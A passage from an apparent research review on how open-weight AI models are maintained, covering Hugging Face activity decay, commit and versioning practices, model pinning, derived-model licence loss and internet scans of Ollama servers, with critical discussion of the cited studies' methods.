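Projects are normally slow to adopt fixes, even for flaws that get less attention. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes almost 14 months for half of affected projects to install a patch for a vulnerable package. Another study they cite found outdated packages in 81.5% of 4,600 GitHub projects. Of the developers asked why they had not replaced packages with known flaws, 69% said they had not known about the flaw.

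These delays occurred even though free tools can warn developers automatically. People who run models get fewer such warnings, so there is little reason to expect them to adopt fixes faster. Declining maintenance explains only some of the unfixed copies, since many copies of a maintained project can also remain unfixed.

### Predicting which projects will stop

Having few contributors is the most dependable warning sign researchers have found. In the Python study by Valiev and colleagues, packages with more contributors were much less likely to go dormant, both in their first six months and later. After the first six months, packages that many others depended on also lasted longer, perhaps because their users had a reason to help. Packages under an organisation's GitHub account were about 22% less likely to go dormant than those under a personal account. This does not contradict the finding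 about companies, because an informal group can also open an organisation account. The difference may be partly because more serious projects open such accounts.

A slowdown in releases is a weak sign of abandonment, because many healthy libraries also slow down as they mature. Hasan and colleagues divided each library's life into quarters and compared the pace of releases. The most common pattern among abandoned libraries, a fast start, a slow second quarter and then nothing until the final release, appeared in 5.7% of them and 2.8% of active ones. But a gentler slowdown, from fast through normal to slow, was about twice as common among active libraries (4.9%) as among abandoned ones (2.4%).

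Combining many signs gives better predictions of abandonment. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Abandonment of Open Source Software Projects with An Integrated Feature Framework*, collected 115,466 GitHub repositories with at least 32 stars. They labelled a repository as abandoned if its owner had archived it or written that work had ended. Searching for words such as "deprecated" was not enough to identify these statements. The researchers checked 1,174 repositories that contained such words and found that only 404 were announcing the end of the project. In the rest, the words often referred to an old version or one component.

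The final collection contains 57,733 abandoned repositories, exactly half of the total. That share results from how the researchers built the dataset, so it doesn't measure how likely a project is to be abandoned. The dataset also leaves out most projects that stopped without a notice.

The researchers scored their predictions with the concordance index, which measures how well a method ranks projects by risk. It is the share of pairs that the method ranked correctly, counting only pairs in which one project is known to have ended before the other. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

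The five projects in the earlier example form eight usable pairs. A ended before the other four, B before C, D and E, and D before E. C cannot be compared with D or E, because nobody knows whether it outlived them. If a method ranks the projects, from most to least at risk, as A, C, B, D, E, it gets only B and C in the wrong order, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. The score depends only on order, so the method would still score 0.875 if every lifespan it predicted were ten times as long.

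Xu and colleagues' method scored 0.748 using simple counts such as stars, commits and reported issues, and 0.846 when they added information about users, maintainers and the balance of work. The three most influential signs were the time since a maintainer was last active, how much experienced users engaged with the project, and how evenly contributors shared the work. This supports the Python finding that a broad group of contributors matters. The time since the last activity calls for more caution because an owner may stop work long before archiving the project, in which case the method is partly detecting an abandonment that has already happened.

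Stars gave poor warning of abandonment in at least one case. Electronic WeChat, an unofficial Mac version of a Chinese messaging app, kept its stars while experienced users and maintainers gradually left. The project ended after Tencent, which owns the app, released a new official version. Stars partly reflect a project's past popularity, and the download total on a model's page may mislead in the same way.

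Xu and colleagues also tested their method on software that people rely on, using 278 projects behind packages in openEuler, a version of the Linux operating system. From data up to 1 July 2018, they predicted which projects would end within six months. Seven did, and the method caught three of them with no false alarms. Its predictions were correct for 98.6% of the projects, only slightly better than the 97.5% it would have achieved by predicting that none would end.

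With only seven cases, the detection rate is very uncertain. The researchers re-examined the four projects the method had missed and found that most had ended abruptly or without clear early signs. This fits the reasons contributors gave for leaving. A new job can end someone's work within weeks, without any earlier sign in the project's history.

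## How activity around published models rises and falls

Researchers have used the public record on Hugging Face, including comments, proposed changes, commits and version labels, to measure how long people stay interested in a model and what its owner changes after release. Most of their data come from 2023 and 2024, and their categories do not separate safety fixes from other changes.

### Discussion fades within weeks

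Choksi and colleagues collected the records of 1,122,334 models, covering May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 (8.5%) had any comments or pull requests. On average, those models had about two participants, who each contributed 1.58 comments or pull requests.

Activity on a model's page lasted 43.49 days on average, counting stray comments and automated messages that arrived long after the main discussion ended. Most models had much shorter periods of activity, but a few long ones raised the average.

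Models released late in the study also pull the average down. One released in November 2024 could have only a few weeks of activity before data collection ended, and developers released 15 times as many models in the last three months of the study as in the first three. A plain average counts these models' discussions as finished, so survival analysis would probably give a longer typical life.

Choksi and colleagues lined up models by the date of their first comment or pull request and averaged the activity in each later week. The numbers of comments and participants fell sharply over the first 50 days and then stayed low. Their graph covers only models with at least 100 days of activity. The models that people discussed were active for an average of 43 days, so the graph must leave out more than half of them. Activity would presumably fall faster if all of them were included.

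Measuring time from a model's first comment also exaggerates the initial drop. If a model received comments at random for years, one every ten weeks on average, its first week on the graph would always contain a comment, because the graph starts there, while later weeks would average a tenth of a comment. Activity would appear to fall by about 90% after the first week, even though interest had not changed. This effect can't explain a decline that lasted seven weeks, so the early burst of interest is probably real. But the height of the first peak is a poor measure of how much interest was lost.

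The study also reports a stronger decline in larger communities. For each model with at least ten participants, the researchers calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which measures whether a series of numbers tends to rise or fall. It compares every pair of weeks, subtracts the number of pairs in which activity fell from the number in which it rose, and divides by the total number of pairs. Scores range from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises.

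Suppose a model gets 9, 6, 7, 2 and 1 comments in five successive weeks. Those weeks form ten pairs. Activity rises in one of them (from 6 to 7) and falls in the other nine, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

Models with more than 100 participants consistently scored below −0.3. If no weeks are tied, a score of −0.3 means that activity fell in 65% of the pairs of weeks and rose in 35%. Choksi and colleagues contrast this with open-source software, where popular projects tend to last longer. τ measures how consistent a decline is, not how steep. Comment counts of 1,000, 999 and 998 score −1, as do counts of 1,000, 10 and 0. A large community could therefore decline consistently and still be busier after a year than a small one ever was.

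Busy pages also give clearer data. On a quiet page, most weeks have no comments and the few that arrive do so at random times, so the score tends to stay near zero. This may explain some of the difference between large and small communities.

A fall in comments is also weak evidence of a fall in upkeep, because people mostly comment to ask for help and have less reason to comment once their problems are solved. On the page for Meta's Llama 3 8B, a thread about rejected access requests drew 53 responses. Some users on the page recommended copies of the weights that other people had re-uploaded, which Meta could not update.

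Some discussion also takes place outside Hugging Face. EleutherAI, which develops open models, has an active community of contributors, but they mostly talk on the chat service Discord and use Hugging Face to store weights. A few Hugging Face pages stayed active for a long time, including those of the language model BLOOM, the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, and Whisper and Geneformer, where people kept answering questions.

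### Moving on to the next release

The number of comments on Hugging Face was 769% higher in the last three months of the study than in the first three, but releases grew even faster, so comments per new release fell by about 40%. Choksi and colleagues report a fairly stable average of 2.61 comments per model at the start and 2.75 at the end, which presumably counts only models with at least one comment. If so, a growing share of models had none.

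They explain the short bursts as the work of "nomadic" communities, which gather around one release and then leave for the next. Their main example is models tagged MLX, after Apple's software for running AI on its own chips. Comments jumped when one of these models came out, soon fell off, and jumped again on the page of a later model. Many came from people having trouble running the model. The researchers found similar waves among models for image generation, finance and role-playing. In one role-playing community, much of the activity followed releases by a single user who posted quantised copies that were easy to run.

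The evidence for this movement is the timing of the waves, but the timing would look much the same if each release attracted new people. The role-playing example still shows how much the adoption of fixes can depend on one volunteer.

Choksi and colleagues compare the pattern to a hostile fork every 50 days. The comparison fits when users leave for a rival developer's model, but moving from one version of Llama to the next looks more like an ordinary software upgrade. In that case, the developer is still active and can still receive reports, even if nobody comments on the old version's page.

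### What owners change

Commits are a more direct sign of upkeep than comments, because each one records a change to a file. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models as they stood in November 2023. The median model had three commits and one author, and 71% had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days. Most changes therefore came in quick bursts, probably while owners were first uploading their files.

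A model's repository can have many commits without anyone maintaining the model. One repository had 97,237 commits. Totals that large mostly came from automatic commits, such as those made by programs that saved the weights after every training step.

The researchers trained a program to sort 2.76 million commits, by their messages, into three traditional categories of software maintenance. About 2% of commits fell into more than one category or none.

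| Type of commit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfective: improves or tidies what is there | 89.3% | Updating the file that splits text into tokens |
| Adaptive: adds a feature or variant | 6.1% | Adding a copy of the weights in safetensors format |
| Corrective: repairs an error | 2.46% | Fixing a typing mistake |

With an average of 7.16 commits per model, this is about one corrective commit for every six models, including spelling corrections. The true number of safety fixes could be lower or higher. The program labelled routine messages such as "update pytorch_model.bin" as perfective, although new weights uploaded with that message might repair a serious fault. It labelled the safetensors copy as adaptive, although switching to that format can be a safety fix.

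The sorting was also too inaccurate to measure such a small category. When Castaño and colleagues checked 125 commits by hand, they agreed with the program on 86%. At that rate, misclassified commits could easily outnumber the real corrections.

They then used an algorithm to divide the models into two groups, based on measures such as the number of commits, the gaps between them and the share of closed discussions. It placed 16.4% of models in a "high maintenance" group, which averaged 28.7 commits, and the rest in a "low maintenance" group, which averaged three. They had told the algorithm to produce two groups, and it would have done so however well owners maintained their models, so the split doesn't show that more than four-fifths were neglected.

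As with JavaScript packages, popular models seem to receive more upkeep. High-maintenance models averaged 11,390 downloads, compared with 241 for the others.

*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the November 2023 data using more detailed categories. It takes a random sample of 50,000 models and uses a language model to sort 235,128 commits into 15 types, allowing several types per commit. The most common were changes to training infrastructure (31%), output data (31%) and project metadata (27%).

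None of the 15 commit types is for security or safety, so a safety fix can be filed under another type, as one of the study's examples shows. The owner of a quantised copy of Vicuna, an early chat model, added a safetensors file with the message "Safetensor added. Use this." The language model used to classify the commits filed this one under output data. To count safety fixes, researchers would have to look at what changed in each file and, for new weights, test the model before and after the change.

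These commit counts predate Llama 3, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, so they are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2026 the site had more than two million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026). About half had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The same review says engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average, but this repeats the 43-day figure from Choksi and colleagues.

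### Changes that users cannot see

When an owner changes a model, its users may be unable to tell what changed. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* and found that only 3,471 (6.6%) had a version number in their names.

In the study's detailed results, 40.87% of the 1.28 million file changes in these repositories were changes to weight files, and version names reflected only 0.66% of those. The abstract instead describes 40.87% as the share of weight-file changes that did not show up in version names or documentation. The 0.66% matches the 3,471 versioned names divided by the 524,419 changes to weight files, so it seems to count one change per name, which makes it a rough estimate. But even if each name had announced ten changes, more than 93% of the changes to weight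 files would have gone unannounced.

Many of these changes may have been routine uploads during training, but users cannot tell that by looking at the weights.

Version numbers, where they exist, are little help in telling what changed in a model. In ordinary software, going from 1.0 to 2.0 usually signals a large change, and going from 1.0 to 1.1 a small one. But Ajibode and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor versions of models. Owners also rarely used tags, which mark one state of a repository as a release that users can return to. In the 2024 study by Castaño and colleagues, only about 550 of 380,000 models had tagged releases.

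Many owners put each new version of a model in a separate repository. The old repository can then look abandoned, and researchers who count only its commits will miss any corrections published in the new one.

Changes can also fail to carry over from one website to another. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models, in two-week periods, and found eight patterns. In the most common pattern (39.4% of families), activity on the two sites overlapped only partly and at irregular times. Often, work continued on Hugging Face after it had faded on GitHub. Only 2.5% of families had frequent and fully matched activity.

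The Hugging Face repository for an Indonesian version of BERT had no activity between 23 June and 22 September 2020. During those months, contributors on GitHub updated the model's description, corrected model names and added a training script. When work on Hugging Face resumed, only a few of these changes appeared there.

In families that started on GitHub, activity on Hugging Face followed after an average of 15.8 days. In the two patterns with no overlap, the average delay was more than 100 days. The oldest families took 24 days on average, and the younger ones took nine.

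These delays measure the timing of activity, not the progress of particular fixes. If a developer repairs a bug on GitHub and corrects a spelling mistake on Hugging Face two weeks later, the data look the same as if the repair had taken two weeks to arrive. The averages may therefore understate how long fixes take to arrive, and some fixes may never arrive. Ajibode and colleagues also compared old families with young ones rather than following the same families as they aged. The longer delays among old families could reflect habits from before developers routinely used both sites.

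### Forecasting adoption

To forecast how many fine-tuned versions people will make of a model, Bhandari and colleagues adapted a formula that Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published in 2013 to describe how scientific papers gather citations:

**c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)**

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tuned versions that people have published within t months of the model's release. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The parameter μ, or "immediacy", sets how soon interest builds, and a larger μ moves the curve later. A larger σ, or "longevity", spreads the interest over a longer time. The "relative fitness", λ, measures how attractive the model is compared with others. The constant m was 30 in the work on citations, roughly the number of references in a paper. Bhandari and colleagues set it to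 1, so the total eventually approaches e^λ − 1.

For an invented model with λ = 5, μ = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| Months since release | Total fine-tuned versions | New versions per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 50 | 12 |
| 12 | 104 | 9 |
| 24 | 137 | 3 |

Interest in this model builds for about half a year and then fades, and the total levels off at about 147.

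The formula works less well on some real models. Of the 50 with the most fine-tuned versions, it failed to fit ten, including several versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Some of the successful fits imply implausible totals. The λ for Llama 2 7B is 17.2, which would mean about 30 million fine-tuned versions eventually, roughly ten times the number of models of all kinds on Hugging Face. A curve can therefore fit the months already observed and still predict poorly when interest will end.

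Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict adoption rather than upkeep. A running total of fine-tuned versions can't fall, so it can't show when people stop using a model. A new fine-tuned version shows that somebody found the model useful, but not that anybody was correcting it. Forecasts could still help a developer decide how long to offer fixes, because some models attract interest late. IBM's models, for example, were fine-tuned little in their early months and considerably more later.

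### Do models decline faster than software?

The average discussion of a model lasted 43 days, while it took about two years for half of a group of Java libraries on Maven Central to be abandoned. The two studies measured different things, so these figures can't be used to compare how quickly developers abandon models and libraries.

| | Models on Hugging Face | Java libraries on Maven Central |
|---|---|---|
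| Start of the clock | First comment or pull request | First release |
| End of the clock | Last comment or pull request | Last release before at least two years of silence |
| Projects included | Models with any discussion | Libraries with more than one release |
| Projects still active at the end | Included in the average as if finished | Counted as not abandoned |

Choksi and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on open-source communities rather than collecting a matching sample of software. If they had counted comments about a single version of a program, they might have found the same burst after release and the same silence later.

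In this respect, a model is more like one version of a program than a whole software project. A family of models such as Llama or Qwen would be closer to a project, as it can stay active for years while activity around its older models declines. But measuring only families would leave out the people who still run an old model.

A fair comparison would follow models and software projects that were as similar as possible at the start. Researchers could choose both from the same months and match them by type of owner, number of contributors and downloads in the first month. They would need to include many popular models, because a random thousand from the 2024 data would contain only about 85 with any discussion. They should track each model and project from its release for at least two years, and use survival analysis to account for those still active at the end.

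The main outcome should be what happens after somebody reports a genuine fault. For each report, the researchers would record whether the owner replied, whether anyone published a fix and how long it took. They would also record whether the fix changed the old release or appeared only in a successor, so they would need to search GitHub and newer repositories as well as the original page.

Quiet projects are hard to study because a model that nobody tests will seem to have no unfixed faults. The researchers could test every project themselves, at the start and again each year, and privately report what they find to the owners. Models and software have different kinds of faults, so the researchers would also have to match the reports by severity.

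Recording whether each fix changes the weights or only the templates and configuration files would help explain any difference between models and software in how long fixes continue. If the main obstacle is the cost of retraining, model owners would probably keep correcting templates and configuration files for about as long as software maintainers keep fixing code, but stop publishing new weights much sooner. If owners have moved on to their next model, both kinds of fix would probably stop at about the same time.

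## Whether fixes reach derived models and the software that uses them

After an owner publishes a fix, it still has to reach the programmers whose software loads the model and the people who have made derived models. Researchers have counted how often software projects change the models they use and how often the makers of derived models repeat the original's licence terms, but they did not track safety fixes in either group.

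### How software projects change their models

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared changes to models with changes to ordinary software libraries in the same projects. They searched GitHub for Python code that loads models from Hugging Face and kept 323 active projects with regular releases. They used a program to list the models named in each release's code. Starting from each project's first use of a model, they compared every release with the next, for a total of 2,814 pairs.

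| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements of one by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | No such category | 38.9% |

When a model has a serious flaw, its users need to replace it or install a corrected version. Only 25 of the 2,814 pairs included a replacement. Some projects maintain several series of releases at once, and in 95% of the 451 series studied, developers never replaced a model. Projects mostly added models and kept the old ones. Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. A project might therefore adopt a safer model for a new feature while still using the flawed one for old features.

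The researchers counted a replacement only if the developer swapped the models in the same file and the same commit, and made the intention clear. Adding the new model in one commit and deleting the old one in a later commit would count as one addition and one removal. But the study recorded only 119 removals among 1,426 changes, so replacements would still be rare even if every removal was part of one.

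The gap between 14.4% and 38.1% is weaker evidence that developers neglect models, because the percentages are measured per release rather than per model or library. Suppose a project uses two models and 20 libraries, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any release. About 4% of releases would then change a model and 33% would change a library, even though the developers update each model as often as each library.

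Developers often update a library by changing its version number in a file, which is easy to count. Most models have no version number, so Banyongrakkul and colleagues had no equivalent change to count. Excluding version updates, additions make up about 62% of library changes and removals about 38%. Developers therefore still appear much more willing to remove a library than a model, but the study can't show whether they are slower to update models than libraries.

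Developers gave a reason for only 328 of the model changes. The most common reason was a new function (37%), followed by gaps in testing (33%). Some developers added a second model to check the first, or a tiny one to speed up automatic tests. A flaw in a model used only in tests would do little harm. Only four changes were responses to poor or inconsistent output, and none of the main reasons was a security flaw. Safety may have motivated some of the unexplained changes. The researchers did not check how many projects were using a model with a known fault.

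These were also relatively well-kept projects, since the researchers had excluded those without recent releases. Neglected software probably replaces its models even less often.

### Fixes under the same name and under a new one

A program can receive a corrected model without any change to its code. Many programs load models with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and often need only one line containing the model's name. The programmer can add a setting called "revision" to say which version to fetch. An older page of the library's documentation, *model sharing*, lists three things it accepts:

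- a branch, which is a line of work that moves forward with each commit
- a tag that the owner has given to a release
- a commit hash, which is a code that identifies one commit permanently

If the programmer leaves the setting out, the library uses the newest commit on the "main" branch. Other tools do the same. For example, the manual for DeepForest, a library that detects trees and birds in images, also gives "main" as the default (*How do I load a pretrained model from Hugging Face?*).

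According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the library stores its local copy of a model's files under the hash of their commit and separately records which commit "main" pointed to. The next time it starts with an internet connection, it can look up "main" again and download whatever has changed.

Most programmers leave this route open, probably without thinking about it. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 popular GitHub projects and found that only 47 (12%) specified a fixed version of the model they loaded, a practice known as pinning. Many of the models were older ones such as BERT, but Banyongrakkul and colleagues report that pinning was just as rare in their more recent data.

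The other 88% would not all receive a fix, because the code on GitHub doesn't show how people run it. A company may copy the weights onto its own server and load them from there for years. What happens after an owner uploads corrected weights to the original repository depends on how the program gets its model:

| What the program loads | When it receives the fix |
|---|---|
| The model's name only | At the next start with an internet connection |
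| The name and a branch | The same, if the owner put the fix on that branch |
| The name and a commit hash | When a programmer changes the hash |
| Files saved on the user's own machine | When someone downloads them again |
| A quantised copy from another repository | After its maker has converted and uploaded the new weights |

Programmers have good reasons to pin a model anyway. A program that accepts every new commit will also accept a bad one, including malicious files from someone who has broken into the owner's account. Even with a well-meant correction, an unpinned program could load the new weights under an old adapter without any error message. Ordinary software guards against such mismatches with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library a program needs, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems have no equivalent.

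None of this helps if the owner publishes the fix under a new name, as owners often do with new versions. Every program that loads the model by its old name keeps getting the old model until a programmer edits the code, and few projects seem to make that change. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found 539 models in use, but could identify only four families in which projects used more than one version. They may have missed others because some model names lack version numbers.

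An owner who wants a fix to spread should therefore upload it to the existing repository, and could keep the old weights available under a tag. But users may not notice that their model has changed.

### Copies in other people's repositories

Many people never download from the original repository. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data. The original developer can't update these copies, but a single repackager that responds quickly could pass a fix on to many users.

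That share covers only models less than a year old at the time of download. Longpre and colleagues left out older models because software keeps downloading them automatically when no one is really using them. For example, the runtime vLLM downloaded a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests. Leaving out older models makes the figures more reliable for new ones, but it provides little evidence about who still uses the old ones, where missing fixes are likely to be a bigger problem.

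Other copies are further removed from the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the labels on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees, with each link one derivation step. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tuned versions and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

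If IBM corrected the original weights, the makers of the quantised copies could repeat the conversion fairly easily. The makers of the five fine-tuned versions would have to repeat their training or find a way to transfer the correction. Anyone who had built on these models would have to wait for the corrected versions. If, to take an invented figure, 30% of makers at each step passed the fix on, it would reach 30% of models one step from the original, 9% at two steps and under 3% at three.

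Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but such long chains are unusual. The counts published by Laufer and colleagues imply the following distribution for 191,072 fine-tuned models:

| Fine-tuning steps from the original | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 150,150 | 79% |
| Two | 29,957 | 16% |
| Three or more | 10,965 | 6% |

So for most fine-tuned models, only one person or team has to act after the original developer does. The counts exclude quantised copies, adapters, merged models and any model whose maker did not record its parent. A developer trying to warn the makers of derived models would have no list of the models with unrecorded parents.

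Warnings on the original model's card may not reach the cards of derived models either. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A developer who accepts an automatic card has probably not copied the original's warnings into it.

### How quickly use restrictions disappear

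Tracking licence terms is one way to measure how much information survives each time one model is derived from another. Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as surveillance or making malware, and expect the makers of derived models to pass these restrictions on. Hugging Face does not copy the restrictions automatically, so each maker has to restate them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories as they stood in October 2025. They used labels, model cards and names to reconstruct about a million links between models, and applied rules to find licences that restrict use. The rules matched human-checked labels on 189 of 200 licences.

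The researchers then calculated what share of the descendants of restricted models still showed a restriction at each step. The share fell quickly, and they fitted an exponential curve to it with a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps. If the curve starts at 100%, the share left after h steps is:

**2^(−h/1.31)**

The curve gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and about 2.5% after seven. It fits the measurements closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The measured shares appear only on a graph in the paper, so these percentages come from the curve rather than from counts of models.

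The paper does measure a related quantity, the share of models that are "auditable", meaning that public information is enough to tell which restrictions apply to them. A model isn't auditable if its own licence or an ancestor's is missing or unrecognised, or if it merges models with conflicting licences and the record doesn't make clear which terms apply. To measure this, the researchers traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models.

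| Derivation steps | Restriction still visible (fitted curve) | Auditable (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35% falling to 12% | Above 50% at some steps |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 9% |

The two columns differ because a model can be auditable even if its licence has no restrictions. If its maker replaces a restrictive licence with a permissive one, the restriction disappears but the new terms are clear. This may be why the auditable share is higher at most depths.

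It's harder to explain why only 38% of models were auditable after one step when 59% still showed a restriction. The counting method may be part of the reason. The curve counts each pairing of a restricted model with a descendant, so a merged model with five restricted ancestors counts five times, while the auditable share counts every model once. A model that shows its own restriction can also fail the audit because of another ancestor.

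The auditable share also rises after the first step before falling again, so no single half-life describes it. Perhaps people prefer to build on well-documented models, which would leave poorly documented ones without descendants. Each row covers a different set of models, and none of the figures tracks one family over time.

Xu and colleagues emphasise the seventh step, where the auditable share first falls below 20%. They call this depth the "governance horizon". It would be six steps with a threshold of 30% and one step with a threshold of 40%. The first step deserves more attention, because most fine-tuned models are only one step from their original. At that depth, 62% of the models in the study were already impossible to audit.

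Missing notices seem to cause more of this loss than deliberate changes do. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. If 15% changed at every step, half of the models would lose their original licence in a little over four steps, about three times the half-life of visible restrictions. That comparison is rough because the pairs include all kinds of licences and apparently leave out models without one. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to more permissive ones, often in violation of the original terms, according to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

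### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues argue that this rapid loss is specific to open-weight models rather than common to open software. For comparison, they looked at Python packages that depend on software under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. They scored each package's licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL and similarly strict licences, then averaged the scores at each step away from the GPL software. The fitted half-life was 6.74 steps, about five times as long as for models.

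That half-life is close to meaningless because the exponential curve fits the data very poorly (R² = 0.13). A curve with a half-life of 6.74 steps falls by about 10% at each step, but the measured average fell by 47% at the first, from 1 to 0.53. It was 0.42 after two steps, stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth, and rose to 0.78 at the sixth, where the average is based on only 80 packages.

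After one step, the Python average of 0.53 is slightly lower than the 59% on the curve for models. The contrast comes from the later steps, where the Python scores level off while the visible restrictions on models keep disappearing.

Even there, the two curves measure different things. The Python study averages how strict the licences are and excludes packages whose licence the researchers couldn't identify. For models, a missing notice counts as a lost restriction, and missing notices are the main problem. The curve for models would probably have fallen more slowly if the researchers had also excluded models without a licence. They acknowledge that the Python comparison tests whether licence terms weaken with distance, not whether information goes missing.

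Another difference is that a Python package that depends on a GPL library normally uses it as a separate component, whereas a derived model contains an altered version of its parent's weights. The comparison makes it plausible that explicit, machine-readable records help preserve information, but it can't separate their effect from that of the other differences between packages and models.

### Why a lost notice is not a lost fix

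The half-life of 1.31 steps describes licence notices and doesn't estimate how quickly safety fixes disappear. Someone has to copy a licence notice, but a correction to the weights passes into any model built from the corrected version, even if the builder leaves the licence blank. Further training may then weaken the correction, and it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

A derived model can also keep its licence notice but lack the fix. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and corrects its weights in June. A model derived in March may display the full licence for years and still have the original fault, while one derived in July may contain the correction even if it has no licence. Whether a fix to the weights reaches a derived model can depend more on when someone copied the parent than on how many steps separate the two models.

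Licence notices are a better guide to what happens to warnings, because both are text that people have to pass on. A hosting site could pass on some of this text automatically. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that filled in missing licence information from a model's ancestors. Applying the rule to half of the models that lacked this information did not move the governance horizon, partly because many had no ancestor with a usable licence. Requiring licence declarations for half of these models moved the horizon from seven steps to an average of 8.5, and requiring them for three-quarters moved it to 19.8.

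Those gains depend partly on a default rule in the simulation, which assigned a restrictive licence to any model with no usable ancestor and counted its status as resolved. A hosting site can assign a licence category by default, but it can't declare a model repaired by default.

A hosting site could, however, put a warning on the page of every known descendant of a faulty model. Xu and colleagues used a program to find models' parents. In a sample of 417 repositories, it found about 94% of the links that another AI model, GPT-5, identified, and about 94% of the links it reported were correct. But it wrongly assigned a parent to roughly three in ten models that had none. A site relying on such a program would need to let owners correct mistakes, and people who never returned to the page still wouldn't see the warning.

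## What scans of running systems show

Repository records show which models people publish and download, but not which ones they keep running. Internet scans, which send requests to huge numbers of addresses and record the responses, give a partial view of that. Ollama suits this method because anyone who can reach it can get its version number and a list of the models on the machine, unless its owner restricts access.

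### Old models on live servers

The security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys looked for Ollama on the public internet for 293 days, from about March to December 2025. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were online only intermittently. About 36% appeared only once, though some of those may be the same home computers reappearing under new addresses. The 13% of hosts (about 23,000 machines) that appeared more than 100 times each produced nearly 76% of the observations. An uncorrected fault matters most on these machines because they stay reachable for months. They resemble the long-lived minority in the earlier use-versus-maintenance formula, although a machine can stay online for a year while its owner changes the models on it.

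Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts, or the days on which each host appeared.

These family names can include modified models and models released under other names. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one server's list of models, which includes a modified model called "llama3.1-uncensored" with the family label "llama" and an empty field for the parent model. Ollama also labels Qwen2.5 and several small DeepSeek-R1 models "qwen2" because they share Qwen2's internal design. SentinelLABS probably relied on these labels.

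| Family label | First release | Next generation with its own label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Llama 4, April 2025 |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | Qwen3, April 2025 |
| Gemma2 | June 2024 | Gemma 3, March 2025 |

Gemma 2 is the clearest case because its label covers a single generation. The model was about nine months old when the scan began, around the time Google released its successor, and 18 months old when the scan ended. Discussion of a model on Hugging Face lasts 43 days on average, so copies of Gemma 2 stayed on people's machines for many months after discussion of it had probably died down.

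It is harder to tell how many months. The ranking combines data from the whole scan, and SentinelLABS gives no monthly figures for each family, so Gemma 2's use could have been falling by December. Some owners may also have installed it for the first time in 2025. Estimating a half-life of use would require following the same copies over time.

*Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible*, an undated scan by Malware Patrol, found similar results in a sample of 4,400 servers. About 38% ran one of four Ollama versions from January and February 2025, and only about 7% ran the latest. The scan also found version 0.9.0, from May 2025, so those four versions were at least three months old at the time of the scan. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 was on 38% of the servers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so many owners probably installed Ollama to try it and never updated the program.

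A model on a machine's list may also be unused. The average number of models per observation in the SentinelLABS data rose from three in March to four in the last months of the year, which suggests that owners add models and seldom delete old ones. Software projects on GitHub showed the same pattern. Hosts on home and telecom networks had the longest lists but were less likely to be running a model when scanned. Even 5,000 hosts that were online 87% of the time ran an average of 1.8 models. Ollama can separately list the models loaded in memory, so a ranking based on those would be better evidence of use.

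### Why a corrected original leaves quantised copies unchanged

Most of the models in the SentinelLABS scan were compressed copies. Formats that store weights in four bits made up 72% of the observed quantisations, compared with 19% for 16-bit formats. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts.

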